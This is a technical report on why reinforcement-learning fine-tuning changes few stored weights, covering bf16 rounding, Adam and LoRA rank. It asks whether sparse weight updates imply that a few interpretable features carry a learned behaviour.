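# Sparse weight updates from reinforcement learning and sparse features: what each shows about a learned behaviour

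## Three things that can be sparse: weights, ranks and features

A large language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of stored numbers. Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further for a purpose such as following instructions or solving mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning (RL) is one way to fine-tune. The model writes outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely.

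RL fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal while leaving most of its weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found changes in only 5–30% of the weights. Other researchers have come close to the results of full fine-tuning by training tiny add-on matrices, called adapters, beside a frozen model. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a model, have had some success in describing its internal state as a sum of a few recognisable components, called features. These findings concern three different quantities: the number of weights changed, the rank of the added matrices, and the number of active features. A change to few weights therefore doesn't by itself show that the new behaviour lies in a few features that a person could read.

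### Weights, activations and two ways to fine-tune

For each token, every layer of the model produces a vector of numbers called an activation. The model's weights are arranged in matrices, and a weight matrix W turns one activation x into another, y = Wx. Each entry of y is a weighted sum of the entries of x. If W has the rows (2, 0) and (1, −1), and x = (3, 1), then y = (6, 2). Changing the −1 to 0 makes y = (6, 3). The same change has no effect when the second entry of x is zero, because the effect of changing a weight depends on the activation entry it multiplies.

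The layers of a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, communicate through a shared vector for each token, which has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream through one linear map, does its computation, and adds the result back through another. At any depth, the stream is therefore the token's initial vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. What one layer writes stays there until another layer cancels it, so a layer near the end can directly read what a layer near the start wrote.

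The coordinate axes of the stream have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the whole stream, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no reason to expect the 700th entry of the vector to mean anything in particular. Any meaning in the stream lies in directions that researchers have to find.

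Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example texts by raising the probability of each target token given the tokens before it. The target may be something the model would never have written. RL fine-tuning instead trains on the model's own outputs. In mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for such checkable rewards. The model samples a group of answers to each question, and the program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 16 of 64 answers are right, each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes every token of the positively scored answers more likely and every token of the others less likely,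 with a limit on the size of each step and a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO with rewards from a second trained model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for example, uses GRPO with a checking program instead. Below, "base model" means the model just before the RL fine-tuning under study, whatever its earlier training, and "RL-tuned model" means the model after that fine-tuning.

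### Counting changed weights, and counting directions

Subtract the base model's weights from the RL-tuned model's and the difference is the weight update. The simplest thing to count in it is how many entries are zero:

update sparsity = 1 − (number of changed weights) / (number of all weights)

If a matrix has a million weights and training changed 150,000 of them, the update sparsity is 85%. Calculating this requires a rule for what counts as changed. Mukherjee and colleagues treat two values as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001, because their models store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. They also warn that a sparse update does not make a sparse model. If the base model's weights are nearly all non-zero, so are the RL-tuned model's.

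The other count for a weight update is its rank, the number of independent directions in which it can change the output. The simplest nonzero case is a rank-one update, which is a column b multiplied by a row a. Given an input x, it adds (a·x)b to the output. The row a determines the number a·x, which sets how strongly the update responds to x, and the change is always along b.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, turned this into a method of training. They freeze the original matrix W and learn two thin matrices beside it, so that

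W' = W + BA

where A has r rows, B has r columns, and the rank of BA is therefore at most r. B starts at zero, which means that training begins exactly at the original model, and after training one can add BA into W and forget that it was ever separate. In GPT-3, whose layers have a width of 12,288, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough. A square matrix of that width has about 151 million entries. A rank-one LoRA adapter for it has 24,576 trainable numbers.

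Whether an update is sparse is independent of whether it is low-rank. If training changes every diagonal entry of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and nothing else, 99.9% of the weights are unchanged, yet the update has the full rank of 1,000. A rank-one update in which neither a nor b contains a zero changes every weight in the matrix. RL updates are closer to the first case, since Mukherjee and colleagues found them both sparse and almost full-rank. The success of small adapters therefore does not explain why so many weights are unchanged, nor do the unchanged weights explain why small adapters succeed. Anyone who argues from the premise that an update is small has to specify whether they mean sparse or low-rank.

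A LoRA adapter is also hard to interpret directly because its inner directions are not unique. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) points out that BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA) for any invertible r × r matrix M. The r inner directions can therefore be mixed in infinitely many ways without changing the model, so anyone who inspects them one at a time is inspecting an arbitrary choice. At rank one, there is a single direction, fixed apart from scale and sign. But the same paper argues that this direction will still mix meanings, because it has to carry everything that the fine-tuning taught.

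### Features, and more of them than there is room for

A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for something a person can describe, such as "this text is in French". In this picture, an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the picture its standard form in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but acknowledged that they had no satisfactory definition of a feature. They considered "any function of the input", which is too broad, and "a property that humans understand", which leaves out properties that a model has discovered and people have not. They settled, loosely, on a property that would reliably have its own neuron in a large enough network. This report uses the human-centred definition because its question is about features that people can read. The definition therefore excludes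 directions that nobody can describe, which a model may well use.

A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions. Models appear to store more than n features by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand, in which three features lie in a plane at 120° to one another. Projecting the activation onto a feature's direction and replacing any negative result with zero gives a reading of that feature's strength. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the projections are 1, −½ and −½, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which are exactly the strengths of the three features.

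If the first two features are present together, the projections are ½, ½ and −1, so each of the two appears at half its true strength. If all three are present equally, their directions cancel, and the activation is the same as when no features are present. This arrangement therefore works only if the features rarely occur together.

Such arrangements can arise from training alone. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. These were toy networks, and the researchers said it was very unclear how much would carry over to real ones. High-dimensional spaces do at least have much more room than a plane,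 because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

Superposition would explain why individual neurons are usually hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic.

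### Dictionaries, for one model and for two

Bricken and colleagues' remedy was to learn the feature directions from data. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that approximates each activation x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed vector, the d's are the learned directions (together, the dictionary), and the f's say how active each feature is on this token. An encoder computes each f from x and replaces negative values with zero. A decoder then reconstructs x by adding b to the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its f. Training penalises both the distance between x and its reconstruction and the total activity of the features. The second penalty drives most of the f's to zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons and studied 4,096 of the resulting features in detail. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly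 and colleagues (2024) used up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. One of their features responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly to similar bridges and nearby sights. On a sentence about an old fort below the bridge, the SAE might reconstruct the activation from a large amount of that feature's direction, a smaller amount of one for military buildings, and a few hundred others.

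A crosscoder does this for two models at once. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) feed the activations of both models on the same text into one encoder, which produces a single list of feature strengths. Each feature has a decoder direction for each model, and the lengths of the two directions show whether the feature is shared or specific to one model. For example, a feature for French text with lengths of 1.0 in the base model and 1.1 in the RL-tuned model would be shared, while a feature for the start of a calculator call with lengths of 0 and 1.2 would be specific to the RL-tuned model. A length can fall to zero because the training penalty multiplies each feature's activity by the sum of its two lengths, so removing a direction that does nothing for its model lowers the penalty.

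A dictionary gives only an estimate of the features, and a rougher one than the vivid examples suggest. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and in the largest of them about 65% of the features never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. They also separate claims that readers easily confuse, such as that a property can be decoded from an activation, that a method has found the direction that encodes it, and that the model uses that direction to produce its output. Crosscoders have a further problem. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues observed in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the features exclusive to one model, which a comparison of two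 models is meant to find, tend to be more polysemantic than the others and active on more tokens.

### Few active, few changed, few responsible

"Only a few features" can mean that few are active on a token, which is sparse activity. In the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, which had as many as 34 million features, an average of fewer than 300 were active on a token. The SAE training penalty produces this sparsity whether or not the model has been fine-tuned, so it doesn't show what a given round of fine-tuning did. A model could have 50 active features on every token both before and after RL, even if RL had replaced all of them.

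The difference between a model before and after training is sparse if training changed few features. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its pretrained version, using a crosscoder with a million features, and found between four and five thousand specific to each model. That is only about half a percent of the total, but it is still thousands of features, most of which they could not readily interpret. For RL in particular, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) followed one fixed set of SAE features through 13 checkpoints of a GRPO run and found the substantial change concentrated in about ten. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) fitted one crosscoder to a base model, an SFT model and an RL-tuned model, and found far fewer features specific to the RL-tuned model than to the SFT model. So sparse differences do occur, at least as these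 tools measure them.

Even a sparse difference leaves open whether the changed features produce the behaviour. Ten features might shift the most and have little to do with why the model now solves more problems. The property that matters is the feature sparsity of a behaviour: changing a few features accounts for most of the behaviour's difference between the two models. One way to make this exact is to take the RL-tuned model, set a chosen group of features back to the values that they have in the base model, and measure how much of the gain disappears:

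share explained = (RL-tuned score − score with the features set back) / (RL-tuned score − base score)

Suppose the base model solves 20% of a set of problems and the RL-tuned model solves 60%. If resetting five features to their base-model values lowers the score to 28%, those five account for 32 of the 40 points gained, or 80%. If it takes 5,000 features to produce the same drop, the behaviour is not feature-sparse in any useful sense, however few weights changed.

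### The inference from few weights to few features

This report examines the inference that if RL changed few of the weights, or a tiny adapter was enough to teach the task, then a few readable features carry the new behaviour. Several published claims come close to this. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) describes RL updates as sparse and low-rank, and concludes that the gains come from adjustments "within a small set of critical subspaces". *Sparsity Curse* (2026), which also measures update sparsity, says that RL focuses its updates on "a few key neurons". Neither paper's claim is about readable features, which are not the same as subspaces or neurons, but a reader could easily infer the full conclusion from either one.

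*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) takes a more careful approach. It deliberately keeps the weight difference minimal so that there is less to interpret. It trains a rank-one adapter on reasoning transcripts from another model, using SFT and no RL, and then examines what the adapter's directions respond to. The small update makes the investigation easier, but the evidence about what the directions mean comes from this examination. The paper finds them about as interpretable as ordinary neurons, which is a modest result because neurons are often hard to interpret.

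The inference holds without examining the features only if three things are true. A small change in the weights must change only a few features across all the text where the behaviour appears. A person must be able to describe those features, and they must be responsible for the behaviour, in the sense of the share explained above. Neither the number of changed weights nor the rank of an adapter measures any of these.

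Changed weights are easy to count by subtracting one model's weights from the other's. If a low count guaranteed that only a few features carried the trained behaviour, an auditor would know in advance that there were only a few features to monitor, and could switch off an unwanted behaviour by suppressing them. Bricken and colleagues hoped that a good dictionary could be used, among other things, to monitor a network for a specific feature and to change its behaviour predictably by changing a feature's value. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that an auditor might review a fine-tuned model by examining what changed, as programmers do with a new version of software. They add that many theoretical arguments about risk single out fine-tuned models, especially those fine-tuned with RL. In some cases, a few features do seem to carry the trained behaviour. For example, in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool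 Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) could steer a small model's use of tools with a single crosscoder feature.

If the inference fails, the same watch list could falsely reassure an auditor. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026), SAEs trained on a base model's activations failed to reconstruct what LoRA adapters had added, so an auditor who relied on them could miss what fine-tuning had changed. The paper's remedy is to train a new SAE on the adapter's own contribution. That may well work, but it requires studying the features directly, which counting changed weights had seemed to make unnecessary.

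## How many weights RL changes, and why most look unchanged

For their main count, Mukherjee and colleagues downloaded models that developers had published both before and after the RL stage, and subtracted one set of weights from the other. The pairs covered seven training algorithms. Some, like GRPO, train on answers that the model has just written. Others, like Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), usually train on a fixed collection of better and worse answers, and count as RL only in a loose sense.

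Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights in these models were the same after RL as before. The low figure is for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that DeepSeek trained with GRPO, and the high one is for Eurus-7b, which was trained with another preference method. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went through more than 8,000 steps of RL with no SFT beforehand, 86.0% of the weights stayed the same. By contrast, only 6–15% stayed the same in the three SFT models that Mukherjee and colleagues checked.

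The changed weights were spread across the layers, with a similar share in nearly every matrix. The exception was the small sets of weights that rescale activations between layers, which hardly changed. *Sparsity Curse* reports that most RL updates in 7-billion-parameter models were in the middle layers, so the even spread may not hold everywhere. The updates had nearly full rank (on average 99.2–99.8% of the maximum in the four models measured), which follows almost automatically from such scattered changes. A large matrix with a fifth of its entries filled in at random nearly always has full rank, and rank counts a very faint direction the same as a strong one.

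### Retraining only the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues call the changed weights a subnetwork, and they tested whether training it alone would be enough. They trained all of a model's weights, noted which had changed, reset the model to its starting weights, and trained it again on the same data with every other weight frozen. They did this once with DPO and once with PRIME, an on-policy algorithm (one that trains on the model's current outputs). The second model did at least as well as the first. With PRIME it solved 72.2% of a standard set of mathematics problems, against 69.8% for full training. With DPO it averaged 41.9% over five tests, against 40.3%.

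The final weights were also similar. At the usual tolerance of 10⁻⁵, the two DPO models matched on 94.0% of their weights and the two PRIME models on 90.5%. At a looser tolerance of 10⁻⁴, both pairs matched on all their weights. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that training the subnetwork alone nearly reproduces the fully trained model.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the percentages suggest, because the method guarantees most of the agreement. The researchers froze exactly those weights that had kept their original values in the full run, so these weights match automatically. All the disagreement, 6.0% of the weights for DPO and 9.5% for PRIME, must therefore be among the trainable weights. If their runs were about as sparse as the published DPO and PRIME models, in which 18.6% and 23.0% of the weights changed, then about a third of the trainable weights in the DPO run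 and about two fifths in the PRIME run ended at a different value than in the full run.

The perfect agreement at 10⁻⁴ is even weaker evidence. With Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, each training step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, which peaked at 5×10⁻⁷ in the DPO run and was 5×10⁻⁷ for the model in the PRIME run. A weight therefore needs about 200 steps in the same direction to move by 10⁻⁴.

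The PRIME run went 15 times through a mixture of two sets of mathematics problems, in batches of 64. One set, MATH, has 7,500 training problems, so if the mixture included all of them, the run took at least 1,750 steps. In principle a weight could move by nearly 9×10⁻⁴ in that many steps, so the learning rate doesn't guarantee agreement at 10⁻⁴. But a weight's steps rarely all point the same way. If their directions were random, 1,750 steps would typically move it only √1,750 ≈ 42 steps' worth from its start, or about 2×10⁻⁵. Two models whose weights had each moved that far from a shared starting point would still agree at 10⁻⁴ almost everywhere, whatever they had learned. A more useful check would compare the fully trained model with the untouched base model at the same tolerance. If those two also agree, the 100% agreement is not evidence about the subnetwork.

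The performance result still holds. Freezing roughly four fifths of the weights did not reduce performance, although identifying them required a complete training run.

### Overlap between runs, and the explanation from familiar text

If the subnetwork reflects something about the base model, different training runs should change similar sets of weights. Mukherjee and colleagues trained the same base model twice, changing only the random seed. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights. About 60.5% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with the 36.7% expected if the two sets were unrelated.

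They then varied the seed, the data and the algorithm together, comparing a DPO run with a PRIME run. Of the weights that changed in the DPO run, 59.1% also changed in the PRIME run, against 23.0% expected by chance. Of those that changed in the PRIME run, 33.2% also changed in the DPO run, against 12.9% by chance. They take this as a sign that the pretrained model has a structure that partly carries over between training setups. A simpler possibility is that some weights are easier to change visibly, whatever the training, and the arithmetic of bf16 makes that quite likely.

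They also tested what causes the sparsity. Removing the penalty for drifting from a reference model made almost no difference (68.8% of weights unchanged without it, 69.8% with it). Longer training lowered the unchanged share at first, but in a PRIME run it levelled off at around 80%. *Sparsity Curse* likewise found that sparsity fell gradually during RL training of two smaller models.

The share of weights left unchanged seemed to depend mostly on whether the training text resembled what the model would write anyway. Mukherjee and colleagues sampled answers from a model, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned the model on them with ordinary SFT rather than RL. This left 91.2% of the weights unchanged. DPO on text unlike the model's own output left less than 8% unchanged. Their explanation is that a model needs to change little to fit text it already gives high probability.

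SFT's higher learning rates alone could account for some of the contrast between SFT and RL, and possibly for a lot of it. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) lists the learning rates used to train the published models in the original count. The three SFT models used 2×10⁻⁶, 5×10⁻⁶ and 2×10⁻⁵, while the PRIME model used 5×10⁻⁷. The most direct comparison is between the PRIME model and the SFT model it started from, which was trained at a rate 40 times higher.

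### Why a small step vanishes in bf16

The bf16 format has 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. Near 0.02, which lies between 1/64 and 1/32, the spacing is 1/64 divided by 128, or about 0.00012. The bf16 value closest to 0.02 is about 0.02002, and its neighbours are about 0.01990 and 0.02014. Numbers in between round to the nearest bf16 value. If a training step of 3×10⁻⁶ moves a weight from 0.02002 to 0.020023, the stored value stays at 0.02002. It changes only after the weight has moved half the spacing, about 0.00006, which takes about twenty steps of that size in the same direction.

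By contrast, bf16 values near 0.0001 are only about 5×10⁻⁷ apart, so a step of 3×10⁻⁶ immediately changes a stored weight of that size by several bf16 values.

This table gives the number of steps in one direction that it takes to change the stored value, if each step equals the learning rate and the weight starts exactly on a bf16 value:

| Learning rate | Weight of 0.02 | Weight of 0.001 | Weight of 0.0001 |
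|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10⁻⁷ (the PRIME model) | 123 | 8 | 1 |
| 3×10⁻⁶ (the example above) | 21 | 2 | 1 |
| 2×10⁻⁵ (the SFT model before PRIME) | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The training setup determines whether these invisible steps add up. If the bf16 weights are the only copy, rounding discards each small step, and a weight of 0.02 could receive a thousand of them without changing. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) reports this problem in models that control robots. The standard setup avoids it by keeping a master copy of the weights in float32, a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits. The optimizer updates the master copy, and the software rounds that copy to bf16 for the model's computations. Small steps then accumulate in the master copy until their total is large enough to change the bf16 value.

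### Dense gradients, sparse changes

In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models from three families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using GRPO on mathematics problems at a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁶. After each step, they compared the bf16 weights bit by bit with those from the step before. On average about 99% were identical, and more than 98% were identical even in the steps that changed the most weights.

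Training computes a gradient for each weight, which gives the direction in which to move it and how strongly the training objective depends on it. About 99% of the gradients were non-zero, so training pushed nearly every weight at every step, but rounding hid nearly all of the changes. This contradicts part of the earlier account by Mukherjee and colleagues, who described about 70% of the weights in a PRIME run as untouched throughout training and only a further 8% as receiving gradients that cancelled out.

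The pushes are small because of how Adam works. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and then moves the weight by

step = η · m / √v

where η is the learning rate. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) If every gradient became a thousand times larger, m and √v would both grow a thousandfold and the step would stay the same. A weight with a constant gradient moves by η at each step, and one whose gradient keeps changing sign moves less. Miahi and Belilovsky prove that a step can never exceed 10η with one common group of settings, or about 1.4η with another.

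They combine this with the rounding rule, under which a step is generally invisible if it is smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. A typical step of size η therefore shows immediately only in weights smaller than about 256η, which is 0.00077 at their learning rate. In their five models, 94.8% to 97.6% of the weights are larger than this, and the median weight is between 0.010 and 0.018. So most of the 99% can be predicted from the learning rate and the sizes of the pretrained weights, without knowing what the model is learning.

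In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, the learning rate rose from zero over the first 20 steps. The share of unchanged weights fell as it rose, reaching its lowest point at around step 20, which supports the explanation that rounding hides small updates. They also varied the final learning rate and found that higher rates changed more weights, but their RL runs became unstable above about 5×10⁻⁶. RL therefore tends to operate at learning rates where rounding hides most single-step changes to the weights.

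Adam's rescaling also weakens the simplest version of the familiar-text explanation, which is that familiar text leads to sparser updates by producing smaller gradients, because Adam would scale those gradients back up. Familiar text might still lead to sparser updates by making the gradients less consistent in direction, so that a weight's steps cancel over time. That would need a separate test at matched learning rates.

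The number of weights RL changes can depend heavily on the optimizer. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) replaced Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which multiplies the gradient by the learning rate without Adam's rescaling. RL still worked well but changed only 0.02–0.46% of the weights, in some cases nearly 500 times fewer than with Adam. They attribute this partly to the missing rescaling. The difference probably doesn't mean that the learned behaviour became 500 times more concentrated.

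### What float32 shows

A training run with a float32 master copy has two versions of every weight, and *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counted the changes in both. Across five RL setups with a 30-billion-parameter model, more than 99.4% of the float32 weights changed at each step, but only 0.6–0.7% of the bf16 weights did. In a GRPO run, 2.4% of the weights changed in FP16, which has finer spacing than bf16 for most weights of this size, and 0.07% changed in FP8, an 8-bit format with much coarser spacing. The share of weights that RL appears to change in one step can therefore range from almost none to almost all, depending on the number format.

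In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether sparse updates explain why RL disturbs a model's older abilities less than SFT does. When they repeated the same training in float32 instead of bf16, the resulting models performed identically, but their updates had no sparsity. Every algorithm they tried, including SFT, produced full-rank updates.

This is probably the most important result here for anyone inferring few features from few changed weights. Two versions of the same training performed equally well, but one produced a sparse update and the other a dense one. If update sparsity revealed how many features carry a behaviour, that number would have to depend on whether the developer trained in 16 or 32 bits. The two versions could reach the same scores through different features, but nothing in the result suggests that they do.

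Still, the sparsity is real. A model that runs in bf16 computes with its bf16 weights, so everything the RL-tuned model does differently comes from the weights whose stored values changed. Mukherjee and colleagues report that RL typically changes 5–30% of the weights. In a model with 7 billion weights, that is between 350 million and 2.1 billion, scattered through nearly every matrix.

### A stricter count

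The counting rule used by Mukherjee and colleagues also misses some changes to small weights, because bf16 values are unevenly spaced. For weights above about 0.002, neighbouring bf16 values are more than 10⁻⁵ apart, so the rule's tolerance of 10⁻⁵ has no effect. Below that size, a weight can move by one or more bf16 values and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002, a move of more than a hundred bf16 values that the rule still counts as no change.

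The effect of the tolerance varies a lot between models. In an appendix, Mukherjee and colleagues repeat their count with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸. The share of weights counted as unchanged falls from 96.0% to 71.8% for Eurus-7b and from 80.8% to 52.5% for an RL-tuned Mistral model, but only from 68.5% to 68.1% for the DeepSeek mathematics model.

Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one. They treat a weight w and its new value w′ as equal only if

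|w′ − w| ≤ 0.001 × max(|w|, |w′|)

Two different bf16 values always differ by at least about 0.39% of the larger one, so the test counts a weight as unchanged only if its value is identical before and after training. By this measure, RL left 36.3–91.7% of weights unchanged, and SFT left 0.6–18.8%. The two lowest RL figures, 38.4% and 36.3%, come from unusually long training on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. Three other RL runs from the same base model, on mathematics or code alone, left 45.5–53.8% unchanged.

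The gap between RL and SFT remains under a better test, although the share of weights that RL leaves unchanged is often lower than first reported. Perhaps the fairest single comparison is between two models trained on mathematics from the same 14-billion-parameter base. SFT left 18.8% of the weights unchanged, while GRPO left 68.3% unchanged. A difference in learning rate could account for some of that gap. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate of an RL run, most of the sparsity disappeared.

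*Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that in SFT, too, the share of bf16 weights that change grows with the learning rate, even though the underlying float32 updates can change every weight. Rounding can hide small updates from any kind of training, and RL happens to use smaller updates than SFT.

### The three gates

Zhu and colleagues think that rounding makes an underlying pattern visible. Their theory has three parts, which they call gates, each describing a different influence on the final update.

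The first gate limits the size of a step. Because on-policy RL reweights the model's own answers, a single step shifts the output probabilities only a little. The usual measure of such a shift is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. Zhu and colleagues show that if one step changes the outputs by a KL divergence of at most K, the total length of the weight change is at most about

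√(2K / μ)

where μ is a lower limit on how sensitive the outputs are to the weights, over the directions in which the step moves. Reducing K to a quarter halves the permitted movement. A similar limit applies even without an explicit KL penalty, because GRPO and related algorithms clip the size of each change in probability.

The second gate, called model geometry, determines where the permitted movement goes. A trained weight matrix acts much more strongly on some directions of its input than on others. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into rank-one pieces, ranks these directions by strength, and the strongest are the principal directions. Disturbing them tends to change the outputs a lot, so a step that can change the outputs only slightly can move the weights further in the weaker directions.

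Zhu and colleagues' measurements fit this picture. RL rotated the principal directions only slightly and left their strengths almost the same, while SFT changed both considerably more. To apply the idea to individual weights, they rebuilt each matrix from its strongest directions alone and labelled the largest entries of the result as principal weights. RL changed these less often than chance would predict. They also ran RL on some of the weights while freezing the rest. Learning was slowest when they trained only the principal weights, which made up half of the total. Training the non-principal weights together with the smallest ones, about 70% of the total, closely tracked full training.

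The third gate is rounding. A stored weight changes only if RL moves it by more than about half the spacing between nearby bf16 values. On this account, RL moves the weights it does not favour only slightly, rounding hides those small movements, and the update looks sparse.

They also compared five models tuned with RL from the same base model, using different data and algorithms. The weights that changed in most runs formed stripes, along rows in some attention matrices and along columns in another. In a training run of their own, the pattern appeared early and stayed in place as more weights changed. They conclude that the base model largely determines which weights change.

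### How much does rounding explain?

Zhu and colleagues argue that limited precision can't fully explain the sparsity. Their training software keeps the optimizer's running averages and the gradient sums in float32, so small signals aren't lost. They think the sparsity requires a consistent bias toward particular regions of the weight matrices, which bf16 then exaggerates. Miahi and Belilovsky emphasize learning rate and rounding. They agree that small steps accumulate in the float32 master copy, but point out that a typical weight needs many steps to reach the next bf16 value, so very few changes are visible in bf16 at any one moment.

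Part of this disagreement comes from comparing weights over different lengths of time. Miahi and Belilovsky compare weights one step apart, or at most 32, when more than 97% are still the same. Zhu and colleagues compare the beginning and end of whole training runs. Over thousands of steps, small updates in the same direction add up to a change that survives rounding. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a weight of 0.02 that always moved the same way would visibly change after about 61 steps. If it still has its old value after 3,000 steps, most of its updates must have cancelled out.

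Steps can cancel without any special preference, though. Suppose again that they point in random directions. After 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a weight would typically be about 5.5×10⁻⁵ from its start, slightly less than a weight of 0.02 must move to change its stored value. About 73% of weights of that size would keep their old stored value, as would about 42% of weights near 0.01. This model is crude, since real gradients are neither random nor constant, but its results fall in the range that Zhu and colleagues measured. Rounding and unsteady gradients could plausibly produce the *amount* of sparsity by themselves.

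The location of the changes is harder to explain this way, and it is the stronger part of Zhu and colleagues' case. For each pair of their five runs, they took the weights in one layer that had changed in at least one run and calculated the share that had changed in both. The average was 55–60%, depending on the matrix, against 37–47% by chance. But the chance figure, like the baseline that Mukherjee and colleagues used, is calculated as if every weight were equally likely to change. Because of rounding, a change shows far more easily in a small weight than in a large one, and two runs from the same base model start with the same small weights. Their changed weights would therefore overlap more than the chance figure even if the two runs' updates before rounding were unrelated.

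Zhu and colleagues found that RL changes the smallest weights more often than chance, and they give the same reason. In another experiment, they rotated the axes of some layers without altering what the model computes. The overlap in those layers fell to chance, but rotation also changes which entries are small.

The same doubt applies to a finding from Hu, Zhao and colleagues. In a typical matrix, by the tenth step they compared, about 72% of the weights that changed had already changed in an earlier step. If each step picked 0.6% of the positions at random, the figure would be around 6%. They infer that a persistent set of weights accounts for most of the updates. They may be right, but small weights would produce the same pattern because they can change visibly at almost every step.

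Comparing overlap only among weights of similar size would help settle this. If the overlap stayed well above chance, the base model would be influencing the pushes themselves, as the second gate requires. If it mostly vanished, the shared subnetwork would largely reflect where the small weights are. The measurements of principal directions are better evidence for the second gate than the overlaps, because they depend on how far weights move, not on a count of which ones changed. They still need a comparison with SFT at the same learning rate, since larger steps would also disturb those directions more.

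## How small an adapter can be and still learn the task

The counts so far come from training runs in which every weight could change. Researchers can also limit the update in advance by training only an adapter, and measure how much of the usual improvement they still get. On mathematics, they often get nearly all of it. Rank-one adapters have matched full fine-tuning, and an adapter with 13 trained numbers has produced about two thirds of the usual gain.

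### Rank one against full fine-tuning

In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines compared full fine-tuning with LoRA adapters of ranks 1 to 512. They tried a range of learning rates for each setup and compared the best results. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning, so comparing them at the same rate would have put one at a disadvantage.

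For RL they mainly used Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from Meta. They trained it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on the harder MATH. Even at rank one, LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, as far as they could tell given the noise in RL. They avoided the Qwen models because Alibaba had pretrained them on data that improves their mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what a model learned during RL.

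A larger experiment trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a set of mostly harder problems. At the best learning rate for each setup, training progressed almost identically for all the adapters and for full fine-tuning. Scores on two years of AIME, a competition for strong American school students, were also similar. Both kinds of training led the model to write longer solutions, in which it backtracked and checked its work.

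The learning curves for different ranks are similar partly because of how the adapter is scaled. The standard software multiplies BA by a constant divided by r, which turns the adapter into an average of r rank-one pieces, so the expected first step is the same at every rank. Early in training, the curves were so close that the researchers worried that a bug was preventing the rank setting from having any effect. The scaling doesn't explain why LoRA also matched full fine-tuning, or why the curves for different ranks still matched at the end of long runs.

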